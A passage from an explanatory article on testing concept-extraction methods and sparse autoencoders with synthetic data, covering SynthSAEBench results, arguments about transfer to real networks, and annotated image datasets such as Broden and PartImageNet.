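The figure of a billion features is a guess, but changing it would have little effect on the overlap. For random directions, the overlap grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, so a hundred times as many features would raise it by only about a tenth. A more serious assumption is that the directions are random. A real network might place "dog" and "wolf" close together, and the benchmark has no such geometry. The correlations are also mild. With the standard settings, the random draws of two features typically have a correlation of only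 about 0.05, positive or negative.

On average, 34 features are active in each sample. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents (dictionary entries) and trains on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics chip. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately give it fewer latents than there are true features, because they expect any SAE for a language model to have too few as well. The 12,288 features without a latent still contribute to the activations, and the SAE can reduce its error by mixing parts of them into its latents, which makes clean recovery harder.

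### Three scores

Explained variance measures reconstruction. With $\hat{a}$ for the SAE's reconstruction of $a$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)},$$

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Researchers can compute this on a real language model too. The other two scores need the ground truth.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE learned the right directions. An SAE has no reason to list features in the generator's order, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accordingly counts recovery as complete if it holds after reordering. The MCC pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairing $M$ that gives the highest total similarity, and averages the result. For $L$ latents with directions $w_j$ and $N$ features,

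$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert .$$

In the two-dimensional example, an SAE with two latents that learned $d_1$ and $d_3$ would score a perfect 1.0, even though it missed feature 2, because the average covers only as many features as there are latents. If both latents had learned $d_1$, one would match feature 1 exactly and the other would get 0.6 for its overlap with feature 3. The MCC would then be 0.8, which is generous for an SAE that found one feature out of three. Overlaps in the benchmark itself are much smaller, so duplicates earn less there. (Choi and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different quantity, the correlation between learned and true coefficients.)

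F1 measures how well a latent detects when the true feature closest to it in direction is active. Suppose a feature is active in 100 samples, and its latent fires in 120 samples, including 90 of those 100. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.82. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

### Five kinds of SAE

The SAEs in the comparison differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents, called L0. The standard type, which Cunningham and colleagues used, penalises the total size of the coefficients. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets anything below it to zero. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients for every input. BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch, so complicated inputs can use more.

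A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, addresses feature absorption, a problem that arises when one concept always appears with a more general one. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions and both fire at strength 1 on dogs. Since "dog" never appears without "animal", an SAE can represent a dog with one active latent instead of two by giving its "dog" latent a direction halfway between them. Reconstruction stays perfect, but the "dog" latent's cosine with the true "dog" direction falls to 0.71, and the "animal" latent is inactive on every dog. The Matryoshka version requires the first 128 latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 4,096. If the "animal" latent is in the first group and the "dog" latent is not, leaving "animal" inactive on dogs increases that group's reconstruction error.

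Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. In each of $k$ rounds, they pick the latent whose direction best matches what remains of the activation, then subtract its contribution.

### Results

Each SAE type ran with five random seeds. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page, the benchmark's public documentation, lists these averages for an L0 of 25, roughly the number of active features among the 4,096 most common ones:

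| SAE type | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Standard | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although three of the other types had slightly better reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but the worst F1. Explained variance is the only one of these scores available on a real model, and choosing by it would have selected Matching Pursuit, the type with the least reliable detectors.

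The size of Matryoshka's lead depends on the setting. At an L0 of 20, F1 rises to 0.82 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU and falls to 0.86 for Matryoshka. BatchTopK's MCC at this L0 (0.753) is slightly higher than Matryoshka's (0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's losses at low L0 to latents that almost never fire.

No type of sparse autoencoder came close to perfect scores, even though the activations contained the information needed to detect the features. Logistic regression, a simple supervised classifier, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features when trained on the same activations with the true labels.

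A two-dimensional example helps explain Matching Pursuit's result. Suppose features 1 and 2 both fire at strength 1, giving the activation (1, 1), and the SAE has already learned all three directions perfectly. The activation extends 1.0 along $d_1$, 1.0 along $d_2$ and 1.4 along $d_3$, so Matching Pursuit picks feature 3, which is not active. The remainder is (0.16, −0.12), only 2% of the original squared length, so the reconstruction is excellent even though it uses the wrong feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same effect when they varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. As the features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better, but its MCC and F1 fell.

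Matching Pursuit still learns something about the true features. Its MCC of 0.693 is well above the standard SAE's, and a random direction would score only about 0.15. Its latents point in roughly the right directions more often than they fire at the right times.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy, and Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on recovery. But when they let each feature's strength vary widely, the standard SAE, usually among the worst, had the best MCC. This variation raised MCC and lowered F1 for every type of SAE, because strong firings make a direction easy to learn and weak ones are easy to confuse with overlap from other features.

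### Can a better encoder recover more?

An ordinary SAE computes each coefficient in one pass, from one weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that more flexible encoders, like Matching Pursuit's, tend to exploit overlaps between features. Later results suggest that not all flexible encoders do this.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, use the example of a wet lawn to explain what a single weighted sum misses. Either rain or a sprinkler could have wet the lawn. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes likely, and the sprinkler becomes less likely because rain already accounts for the lawn. In their two-dimensional version, the true probability of the sprinkler falls from 0.29 to 0.03 when the roof reading changes from ambiguous to wet and the lawn reading stays the same. The best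 encoder based on one weighted sum gives 0.14 and 0.06. They prove that no such encoder can be exactly right for every input when two features overlap.

Their own method, BeFOND, updates its coefficients repeatedly and lets overlapping features suppress each other. On a version of the benchmark without the scaling of child strengths, it reached an MCC of 0.81, against 0.76 for Matryoshka. Training took 12 to 14 times as long as for BatchTopK. Vafaii and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions, and their MCC values for the older methods complicate the ranking:

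| SAE type | 1,536 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Matryoshka leads this group at 768 dimensions, the benchmark's standard setting, but not at the lowest or highest number of dimensions. At 256 dimensions, where features overlap most, Matching Pursuit clearly does better. These figures cover only directions, so Matching Pursuit's latents may still fire at the wrong times.

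An AI model also improved the benchmark scores. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, posted in March 2026 by one of the benchmark's creators, describes running Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop of short experiments, with occasional human suggestions. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching logistic regression, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes, which came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that Claude found by itself, adds a refinement step to the encoder. One step helped, but more than three seemed to make the SAE reconstruct better and track the true features worse, much like Matching Pursuit.

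The remaining gap in MCC is smaller than it looks, because an SAE's decoder reached only about 0.87 with 4,096 latents even when the creator gave it the true feature strengths and it had only directions to learn. The creator suspects that Claude partly tuned the method to this one synthetic model. Early trials on real language models were inconclusive, and the refinement step seemed to fail there at the strength that had worked best on the benchmark.

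### Agreement with real language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five behaviours of SAEs on real language models that also appear on the benchmark:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of individual latents despite weaker reconstruction, broadly in line with what Karvonen et al., in *SAEBench*, found on real models.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- SAE latents are worse detectors than supervised classifiers.
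- Raising L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well.

The benchmark's creators conclude that performance on it transfers to real models. The list supports a weaker claim, since it compares the direction of effects but not their size. The agreement is also not wholly independent, because the creators built in hierarchy, correlation and superposition knowing that these cause trouble for SAEs. They make a more modest claim when they describe the benchmark as a lower bound, which an SAE should pass before anyone expects it to work on a language model.

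### Smaller and rival tests

Most papers that propose a new SAE include a synthetic test, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that these tests are too small and too different from each other to compare methods. Many have fewer than ten features, all independent. Others are built to show one effect, such as absorption. For example, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by the same two researchers, used 50 features in 40 dimensions and found that the latents overlapped least with each other when L0 roughly equaled the true number of active features.

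A test of that size lets a researcher inspect every direction and see what went wrong. But it lacks a major source of difficulty in SynthSAEBench, which has thousands of rare features and too few latents to represent them all. Small differences between methods also show up in SynthSAEBench, because F1 scores in its main comparison vary by less than 0.005 between seeds. Those scores are for one fixed set of features, however, and different methods do best on data from other generators.

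In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. With a realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% of them, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 7% to 9%, although all four types explained about 71% of the variance. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK learned a close match for 3 of the 3,200. This space is much more crowded than SynthSAEBench, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions instead of one for every 23. The scoring also differs, because Korznikov and colleagues compare each feature with its nearest latent, so one latent can count for several features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that recovery percentages depend on such matching rules.

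Choi and colleagues tried 16 settings, all with 768 dimensions, about 60 active features, and no hierarchy or correlation between features. When all features were equally common, the average cosine between TopK's latents and the true directions was 0.98 with 3,072 features and 0.18 with 12,288. Their own method, which optimises the coefficients separately for every input, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. They suggest that differences between generators may explain why some earlier studies reported success with SAEs and others reported failure, and say it is unclear which setting best reflects real activations.

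## What does a result on synthetic data establish?

A synthetic test gives an exact score for a method on data that a researcher constructed. People mostly want that score because they hope it indicates how the method will do on a real network. Inferring this from the score requires an argument, and a failed test supports a different argument from a passed one.

### Arguing from failure

1. Finding the concepts is easier in the synthetic data than in a real network.
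2. The method fails on the synthetic data.
3. A method that fails at the easier task will also fail at the harder one.
4. Therefore, the method will fail on a real network.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on this argument when they call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs are built on the assumption that every feature is a direction in activation space, which is true by construction in the benchmark, yet they still recover the features imperfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this result against the common defence that SAEs do badly on language models because the models' features aren't really directions. They place the bottleneck in the SAEs and their training instead. The result shows that SAEs can fail without any non-linear features, but the defence could still be right about language models, where non-linear features and flaws in the SAEs could both be problems.

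The inference also requires that the synthetic task be easier in every respect that matters to the method. A method may exploit structure that real data have and artificial data lack. In tests by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, ACE beat ECLAD on damaged leather but not on the cork-textured letter A, because ACE relies on visible outlines. A researcher who had tested only on the letter A would have rejected ACE, even though it works better on the leather.

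Something similar could happen with SAEs. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpaDE, an SAE designed for concepts that take up several dimensions or that no flat boundary can separate from the rest. SynthSAEBench deliberately includes neither kind, so a mediocre score there would be little evidence of SpaDE's value on a network that has such concepts.

The argument also depends on what counts as failure. No SAE in the original comparison got an F1 above about 0.88, so the argument applies to all of them if anything short of perfection is a failure, but to fewer if 0.88 is good enough. It is most convincing when the failure is large and researchers know its cause. For example, Matching Pursuit picks inactive features because the directions overlap. Directions probably overlap in language models too, which is a specific reason to expect the same failure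 there.

### Arguing from success

The argument from success needs more premises:

1. The method recovers the planted features, and the test network really uses them.
2. Concepts in real networks have the same form as the planted ones, such as a compact region or a single direction.
3. The correlations in real data do not break the method.
4. Settings that researchers tuned with the right answer in hand also work without it.
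5. Therefore, the method will recover the concepts that real networks learn.

Each of the first four can fail.

### Does the network use the planted features?

Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the network learned the intended features. They try to make this likely by keeping the images simple and spreading the distractors evenly over the classes. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025) claims only that a good model must use at least some of the planted patterns if the dataset is well designed. This weaker claim is hard to dispute, because an accurate network has to respond to something that differs between the classes.

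The importance correctness score also assumes that the network uses every aligned concept. Suppose a network trained on the AB dataset detects only the B and answers "A" whenever it finds none. One extraction method correctly gives the B an importance of 1.0 and gives the A and the "+", which it also finds, 0. The A and the B both count as aligned concepts, so the method's importance correctness is their average importance, 0.5. A second method wrongly gives the A an importance of 1.0 as well, and gets a higher score, a perfect 1.0.

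Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts can lower the score below 1. They train many networks with different architectures and seeds. Averaging over these networks helps if they take different shortcuts, but if most of them take the same one, the error remains.

Researchers can avoid the assumption by setting the network's weights by hand, so that they know what it computes. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for feature attribution, pairs synthetic tabular data with handcrafted networks that have perfect accuracy. However, the network is then artificial as well as the data, and real networks, which get their weights from training, may arrange their computations quite differently.

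### Do real concepts have the assumed form?

Every planted element in the ECLAD images has a mask, so the images only test whether a method can find concepts that occupy a region. They don't test for concepts with no particular location, such as the overall brightness of a photograph, which a network may also use. The sensor recordings have the same problem, since CENDRe's time masks were readable when the classes differed in shape but not when they differed in frequency.

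SAEs are built on the assumption that concepts are directions, and each type of SAE adds further assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues derive these from the region of activation space where a latent is active. In standard and JumpReLU SAEs, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. In a TopK SAE, the latents compete and the regions are pyramid-shaped, so concepts have to lie at different angles. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

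For example, suppose activations along one direction represent one concept at a strength of 1 and another at a strength of 3, with 0 meaning that neither is present. A latent that fires above 0.5 fires for both concepts. A latent that fires below 2 catches the weaker concept, but also fires when neither is present. No single threshold isolates the weaker concept, and TopK can't separate the two by angle because they have the same angle.

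Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that neural networks can contain concepts whose meaning depends on magnitude, and that concepts differ in dimension. Truth, for example, seems to lie along one direction, while the days of the week form a circle in a plane. In their own experiments, on data ranging from toy examples to the activations of real models, SAEs missed the concepts that violated the assumptions built into the SAEs.

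An SAE might still represent a circle with several latents together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as a group of dictionary directions whose combinations contain the whole curved shape. An SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover a circle centred on zero, and none of them has to correspond to a particular day. The MCC pairs one latent with one true direction, so it cannot measure how well such a group represents the circle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would like to add curved features to their benchmark, but say scoring them is difficult.

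### Do real correlations break the method?

In the casting factory, defective parts might happen to lie on darker tables. Most synthetic image tests deliberately exclude such correlations because they make it unclear which concepts a method should find. Suppose the "+" appeared in 90% of the A images and 10% of the B images. A network could then reach 90% accuracy from the "+" alone, so if an extraction method rated the "+" as important, the researcher wouldn't know whether the method was wrong. Showing the "+" equally often in both classes avoids this problem, but it also removes the difficulty that a manufacturer would most want to test.

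Some tests include correlations. Holzapfel and colleagues also ran their comparison on confounded variants of the sensor data, and the methods ranked the same. Synthetic activations avoid the dilemma, because the true features stay known however strongly they correlate. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, explained variance rose while F1 fell slightly. This fits earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated features into one latent. On a language model, researchers can measure explained variance but not F1 against the true features, so they would see an improvement even though the SAE had recovered the features less accurately.

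### Does the tuning carry over?

ECLAD-ts's reported score on the sensor data is for the number of concepts that best matched the planted shapes, but an engineer with real bearings can't choose the number that way. In their overlap experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 25 because most SAEs seemed to do well on the benchmark at that value. Researchers can't use F1 or MCC to tune L0 on a language model because they don't know the true features.

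Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how many features synthetic data should have, or how much correlation, hierarchy and superposition. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model. The refinement step from the experiments with Claude is a small example of failed tuning, because the strength that worked best on the benchmark did not seem to work on real language models.

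### Do rankings transfer?

The best method on synthetic data may still be the best on real data, even if the absolute scores don't carry over. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) reports a direct test of this in a neighbouring field, disentanglement, where researchers train a network so that each number in its inner representation tracks one property of a scene, such as an object's colour or size.

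The researchers had a robot arm hold 3D-printed objects in front of cameras and varied seven properties, including shape, background colour and the arm's two angles. They photographed all 1,036,800 combinations and made two simulated copies of the set, one nearly indistinguishable from the photographs and one deliberately crude. They trained six methods on each of the three sets, with five settings and three random seeds, which gave 270 models.

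Models trained on simulated images did poorly on the photographs, but the choice of method and settings transferred better. The researchers took the combination that did best in simulation and compared it with a random one on the photographs. It won 72% of the time when chosen on the realistic simulation and 78% when chosen on the crude one, compared with the 50% expected without any transfer.

This is evidence that rankings can hold when rendered images are replaced with photographs, and that a synthetic test may not need realistic rendering to be useful. However, all three sets show the same scene with the same seven properties, varied independently. Nothing in the photographs resembles the defective part on the dark table. The study also scored how well networks learned to represent known properties, which is a different task from extracting concepts from a trained network.

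Studies of concept extraction usually compare only a handful of methods, which makes agreement between rankings hard to establish. Suppose five methods rank as follows:

| Method | Rank on synthetic data | Rank on real data | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Two pairs of neighbours have swapped places. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is

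$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8 .$$

With only five methods, a correlation of 0.8 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, and 8 of these agree with the synthetic ranking at least this well. Chance alone would therefore produce such agreement 6.7% of the time, or 13% in a two-sided test, which also counts equally strong disagreement. In the two-sided test, only an identical ranking would be significant. The method that ranked first on synthetic data was not the best one on realistic data.

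With ten methods, a correlation of 0.8 between two rankings would be significant at the 1% level. With three, as in the comparison of ECLAD, ACE and ConceptSHAP, two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six. Running more random seeds makes each method's rank more certain, but the comparison still has only three methods.

### What researchers gain from control

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off between realistic data and known answers, and recommends developing methods on synthetic data before testing them with people on real data. On synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could trace Matching Pursuit's poor recovery to overlap between features because they could vary the overlap by itself. They could not have set the overlap or measured the recovery on a language model.

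Automatic scoring also reduces the risk of confirmation bias in interpreting pictures. An engineer who expects a network to respond to scratches may see a scratch in any vague patch near one. Posada-Moreno and colleagues match concepts to elements by distance partly to reduce this bias. People still have to decide which elements matter and how close a match must be, but those decisions are written down and apply equally to every method.

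A philosophical argument also supports using synthetic data. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that people usually identify a network's concepts from examples, but a set of examples doesn't determine what a concept means. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions fit the same pictures. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the problem that when someone points at something and uses a word for it, the word could have several meanings.

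Räz suggests synthetic datasets that label intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, along with the classes. A program could then draw tubes that aren't planes, and planes without bars, and researchers could see which images activate the supposed plane concept. This only works if the program shows the candidate meanings separately. In the AB dataset, the A always has a cork texture, so a concept that covers the A perfectly could mean the letter or the cork. He considers a principled system for labelling the intermediate concepts one of the main challenges.

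### Benchmarks for diagnosis

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built two synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the label. They say the benchmarks are meant to "diagnose models rather than rank them".

In the first benchmark, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by their body parts. A person can correct the predicted concepts, and the model then updates its answer. The researchers imitated a realistic gap in the labels. The true rule depends on whether the feet are pointed or flat, but annotators see only six of the ten foot types and list each one as a separate concept. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy. The bottleneck models did as follows:

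| Concepts the model learned | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those the annotators listed | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, labelled automatically | 71.9% | 53.6% |

With the annotators' list, the model was less accurate than the ordinary network even after perfect corrections. Because the researchers had made the robots, they could find out why. About 40% of the test robots had an unfamiliar foot type that no concept on the list could describe. After all corrections, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others.

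The bottom row is stranger, since correcting the concepts made the model much less accurate. (This row also uses a variant of the model made for automatic labels, so more than one thing changed.) Skirzyński and colleagues suspected leakage, meaning that the concept scores carried information about the label beyond whether each concept was present. To check, they replaced the scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers. This didn't change which concepts the model marked as present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had depended on the extra information. They then saw the same drop on two real datasets.

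They expect a finding to transfer when a real task shares the mechanism behind it. Their second benchmark, on checking completed Sudoku boards, shows what this involves. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct, and the model treats each of these as a concept. If it misjudges each one independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of at least one mistake on a board is

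$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^{27},$$

which is 24% for an error rate of 1% and 56% for an error rate of 3%. In the experiment, lower image resolution made each concept detector only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one error rose from a quarter to more than half. The share that a standard bottleneck model could handle alone at 99% accuracy fell from 80% to 59%.

Skirzyński and colleagues expect the same pattern in document checking, where a form is valid only if every required field is. They also warn that their absolute figures may be too optimistic for real tasks. The expectation about documents is reasonable, but the size of the effect depends on whether errors in different fields are independent. A blurred scan, for example, can cause errors in many fields at once. If each of 27 fields has a 3% error rate, 56% of forms will contain an error when the errors are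 independent, but only 3% will when the fields always fail together.

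## Which datasets have been used to check where a concept is in an image?

People have to mark the concepts in photographs by hand, because photographs don't come with the exact masks that a drawing program can save. Drawing outlines takes much longer than clicking on a point or ticking a word in a list, so most datasets save effort by covering fewer pictures or concepts, or by giving less precise locations. The kind of mark limits what a test can show about where a concept is.

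### Masks, boxes, points and labels

If an annotator has drawn a mask over a bird's beak in a photograph, a researcher can measure how much of the beak an extraction method found and how much of the method's own mask covers other areas, such as the head or the sky.

A box is quicker to draw but usually includes some background. For example, a thin diagonal scratch might cover 100 pixels inside a 50-by-50 box. A method that marks only the scratch gets an IoU of 100/2,500, or 0.04, against the box, while a method that marks the whole box gets 1.0. Boxes work better for compact things such as wheels.

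CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, has points for 15 body parts. A mask for the beak passes the check if it contains the beak point, but so does a mask that covers the entire bird. The other 14 points help a little, since a mask that large contains the tail and leg points too, but they can't show whether a mask extends into the sky. Schwalbe notes that each photograph also has a box around the bird, which would help detect a mask that extends far beyond the bird but not one that extends only slightly.

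A dataset may also mark too few points. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015) aimed to identify patterns found inside a network, using the marked points in a dataset called PASCAL3D+. There were far fewer points than patterns, and the points covered only a small area of each object. The paper therefore introduced its own dataset, ImageNetPart, with boxes drawn around parts of cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains.

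A related test, the pointing game, checks whether the strongest pixel of a heat map lies inside the marked object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that always pointing to the centre gives a good score on this test, because the object often fills the middle of an ordinary photograph.

Labels for whole images can't be used to check where a concept is. CelebA, for example, has 202,599 portraits of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "bald" and "moustache". It also has five marked points on each face, but these don't show where most of the attributes are.

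### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", and a procedure that made it a standard choice for checking where a concept is in an image. Broden combines five older collections and, by Schwalbe's count, has 63,305 images and 1,197 concept classes.

The procedure treats every unit of a convolutional network as a possible concept. A unit here is one channel of a layer, which produces one activation map per picture. Network Dissection has five steps:

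1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record each unit's activation maps.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotators' masks and keep the positions above the threshold. This gives the unit a mask for every image.
4. Compare the unit's masks with the masks for every concept, using IoU.
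5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this exceeds 0.04.

Each pair of unit and concept gets one IoU for the whole dataset. With $M_k(x)$ for the mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the annotators' mask of concept $c$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The sums include only images that have labels of the same type as the concept being tested. Otherwise, a unit that detects wheels would score lower for responding to wheels in images where nobody had labeled any parts.

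Bau and colleagues measured how interpretable a layer is by counting the different concepts its units matched. Early layers mostly matched colours and textures, and later ones matched more objects and parts. Networks that sort pictures by scene, such as "kitchen" or "coast", matched more concepts than networks that name objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects.

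Network Dissection can find a concept only if a single unit represents it. Schwalbe describes a successor, Net2Vec, that learns a weighted combination of units for each concept. The same IoU scoring also works for masks from an extraction method such as ECLAD, since it only compares two masks.

### How low is a threshold of 0.04?

If a unit's mask and the annotators' mask each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough to pass the 0.04 threshold, because 8/192 is just above 0.04. The other 92% of the unit's mask can lie outside the annotators' mask.

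Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that Bau and colleagues never explain this choice. He adds that even the best units they show have an IoU of at most 0.30. For two masks of equal size, that means less than half of each mask overlaps the other. In ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, only a small fraction of the units passed the threshold. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

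The fixed 0.5% in step 2 partly explains the low scores. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label. Suppose black covers 20% of all pixels. A unit that fires only on black pixels still marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so its IoU can't exceed 0.5/20, or 0.025. It fails the test even though everything it marks is black. No unit can pass for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. Rare concepts have the opposite problem, since a unit's mask may be much larger than the total area the annotators marked. A low IoU can therefore result from a difference in size, so 0.30 is not as bad as it seems, but the scores are also hard to interpret.

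Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by saying that other values change how many units pass but not how the networks rank. As a control, they rotated the activation space of one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which replaced the layer's 256 units with random mixtures of those units. A matching change in the next layer would leave the network's predictions unchanged. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. This is good evidence that most of the original matches were not accidents of a low threshold, although the mixtures still matched some concepts.

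The researchers also checked the names by showing raters 15 highlighted image patches for a unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. They did this only for units that people had already described consistently.

| Layer of AlexNet | Raters accepted a name written by people | Raters accepted the name from Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 37% |
| Third | 83% | 54% |
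| Fifth | 91% | 71% |

So the names are often reasonable in late layers, but this experiment tests only whether a name fits the patches, not whether the unit covers the concept's full extent.

Freiesleben also objects that a unit which fires on aeroplanes may not help the network recognise them. He reports that when a follow-up study removed units from the network, accuracy on the affected classes fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He takes the small average drop as evidence against single units representing concepts. It could also mean that other units compensate for the removed ones, which would be unsurprising if 37 units respond to aeroplanes.

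### Broden's vocabulary

The labels in Broden vary a lot in number and precision:

| Type of concept | Classes | Average images per class | Form of annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Label for the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Mask |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Mask |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Mask |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Label for the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Automatic label for every pixel |

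(The classes add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words appear under more than one type.)

Scenes and textures don't test location, because the mask for a kitchen is the entire picture. Suppose a unit fires only on the tiles in a corner of every kitchen, covering 5% of each picture. Its IoU with "kitchen" is 0.05, so it counts as a kitchen detector. It would get the same score if it fired on an equal area of the ceiling instead.

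The vocabulary also limits the names that a unit can get. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit for a concept missing from Broden will score badly even if people would recognise the concept at once. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, gives examples where the procedure's labels differed from people's descriptions. One unit that people described as responding to horizontal lines was labelled "crosswalk", and another that they described as "windows" was labelled "chequered". A crosswalk is a pattern of lines, and windows often form a grid, so both labels may reflect a genuine match and still be misleading.

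Bau and colleagues dropped distinctions of position, such as left and front, when they combined the five collections into Broden. A pixel that one collection labels as part of the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. If a network had a concept for front legs only, the closest label would be "leg", and the concept would score lower for missing the hind legs. A later version, Broden+, merged similar classes and removed the colours and the rarest classes, leaving 57,095 images and 1,002 classes.

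### Object parts

Many of the part labels in Broden come from Pascal-Part, which covers 20 categories, including animals and vehicles. Pascal-Part has 10,000 images according to *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021), but 19,000 according to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

PartImageNet is larger, with 24,095 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes, mostly animals, and 111,960 part masks. He et al. removed pictures with more than one suitable object and those in which an awkward angle or an obstruction hid the parts. This makes the masks easier to use, but it also makes the test easier than one on ordinary photographs.

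The parts are coarse. Every four-legged mammal is labelled with only a head, a body, feet and a tail, and horns count as part of the head. A method that correctly finds a separate concept for horns will therefore look like a poor head detector. There is also no natural boundary between the head and the body, and according to He and colleagues, no rules could be clear enough to make all annotators draw it in the same place. They assigned each group of animals to one team of annotators to keep the masks consistent, but a consistent boundary may still differ from the one a network uses.

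Li and colleagues extended the idea to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet in PartImageNet++. It has 100 photographs per class and 406,364 masks, which took 50 annotators about 8,000 hours. For most classes, the researchers took lists of parts from Wikidata, an online knowledge base, or asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. A ram now has horns. Other decisions look more arbitrary:

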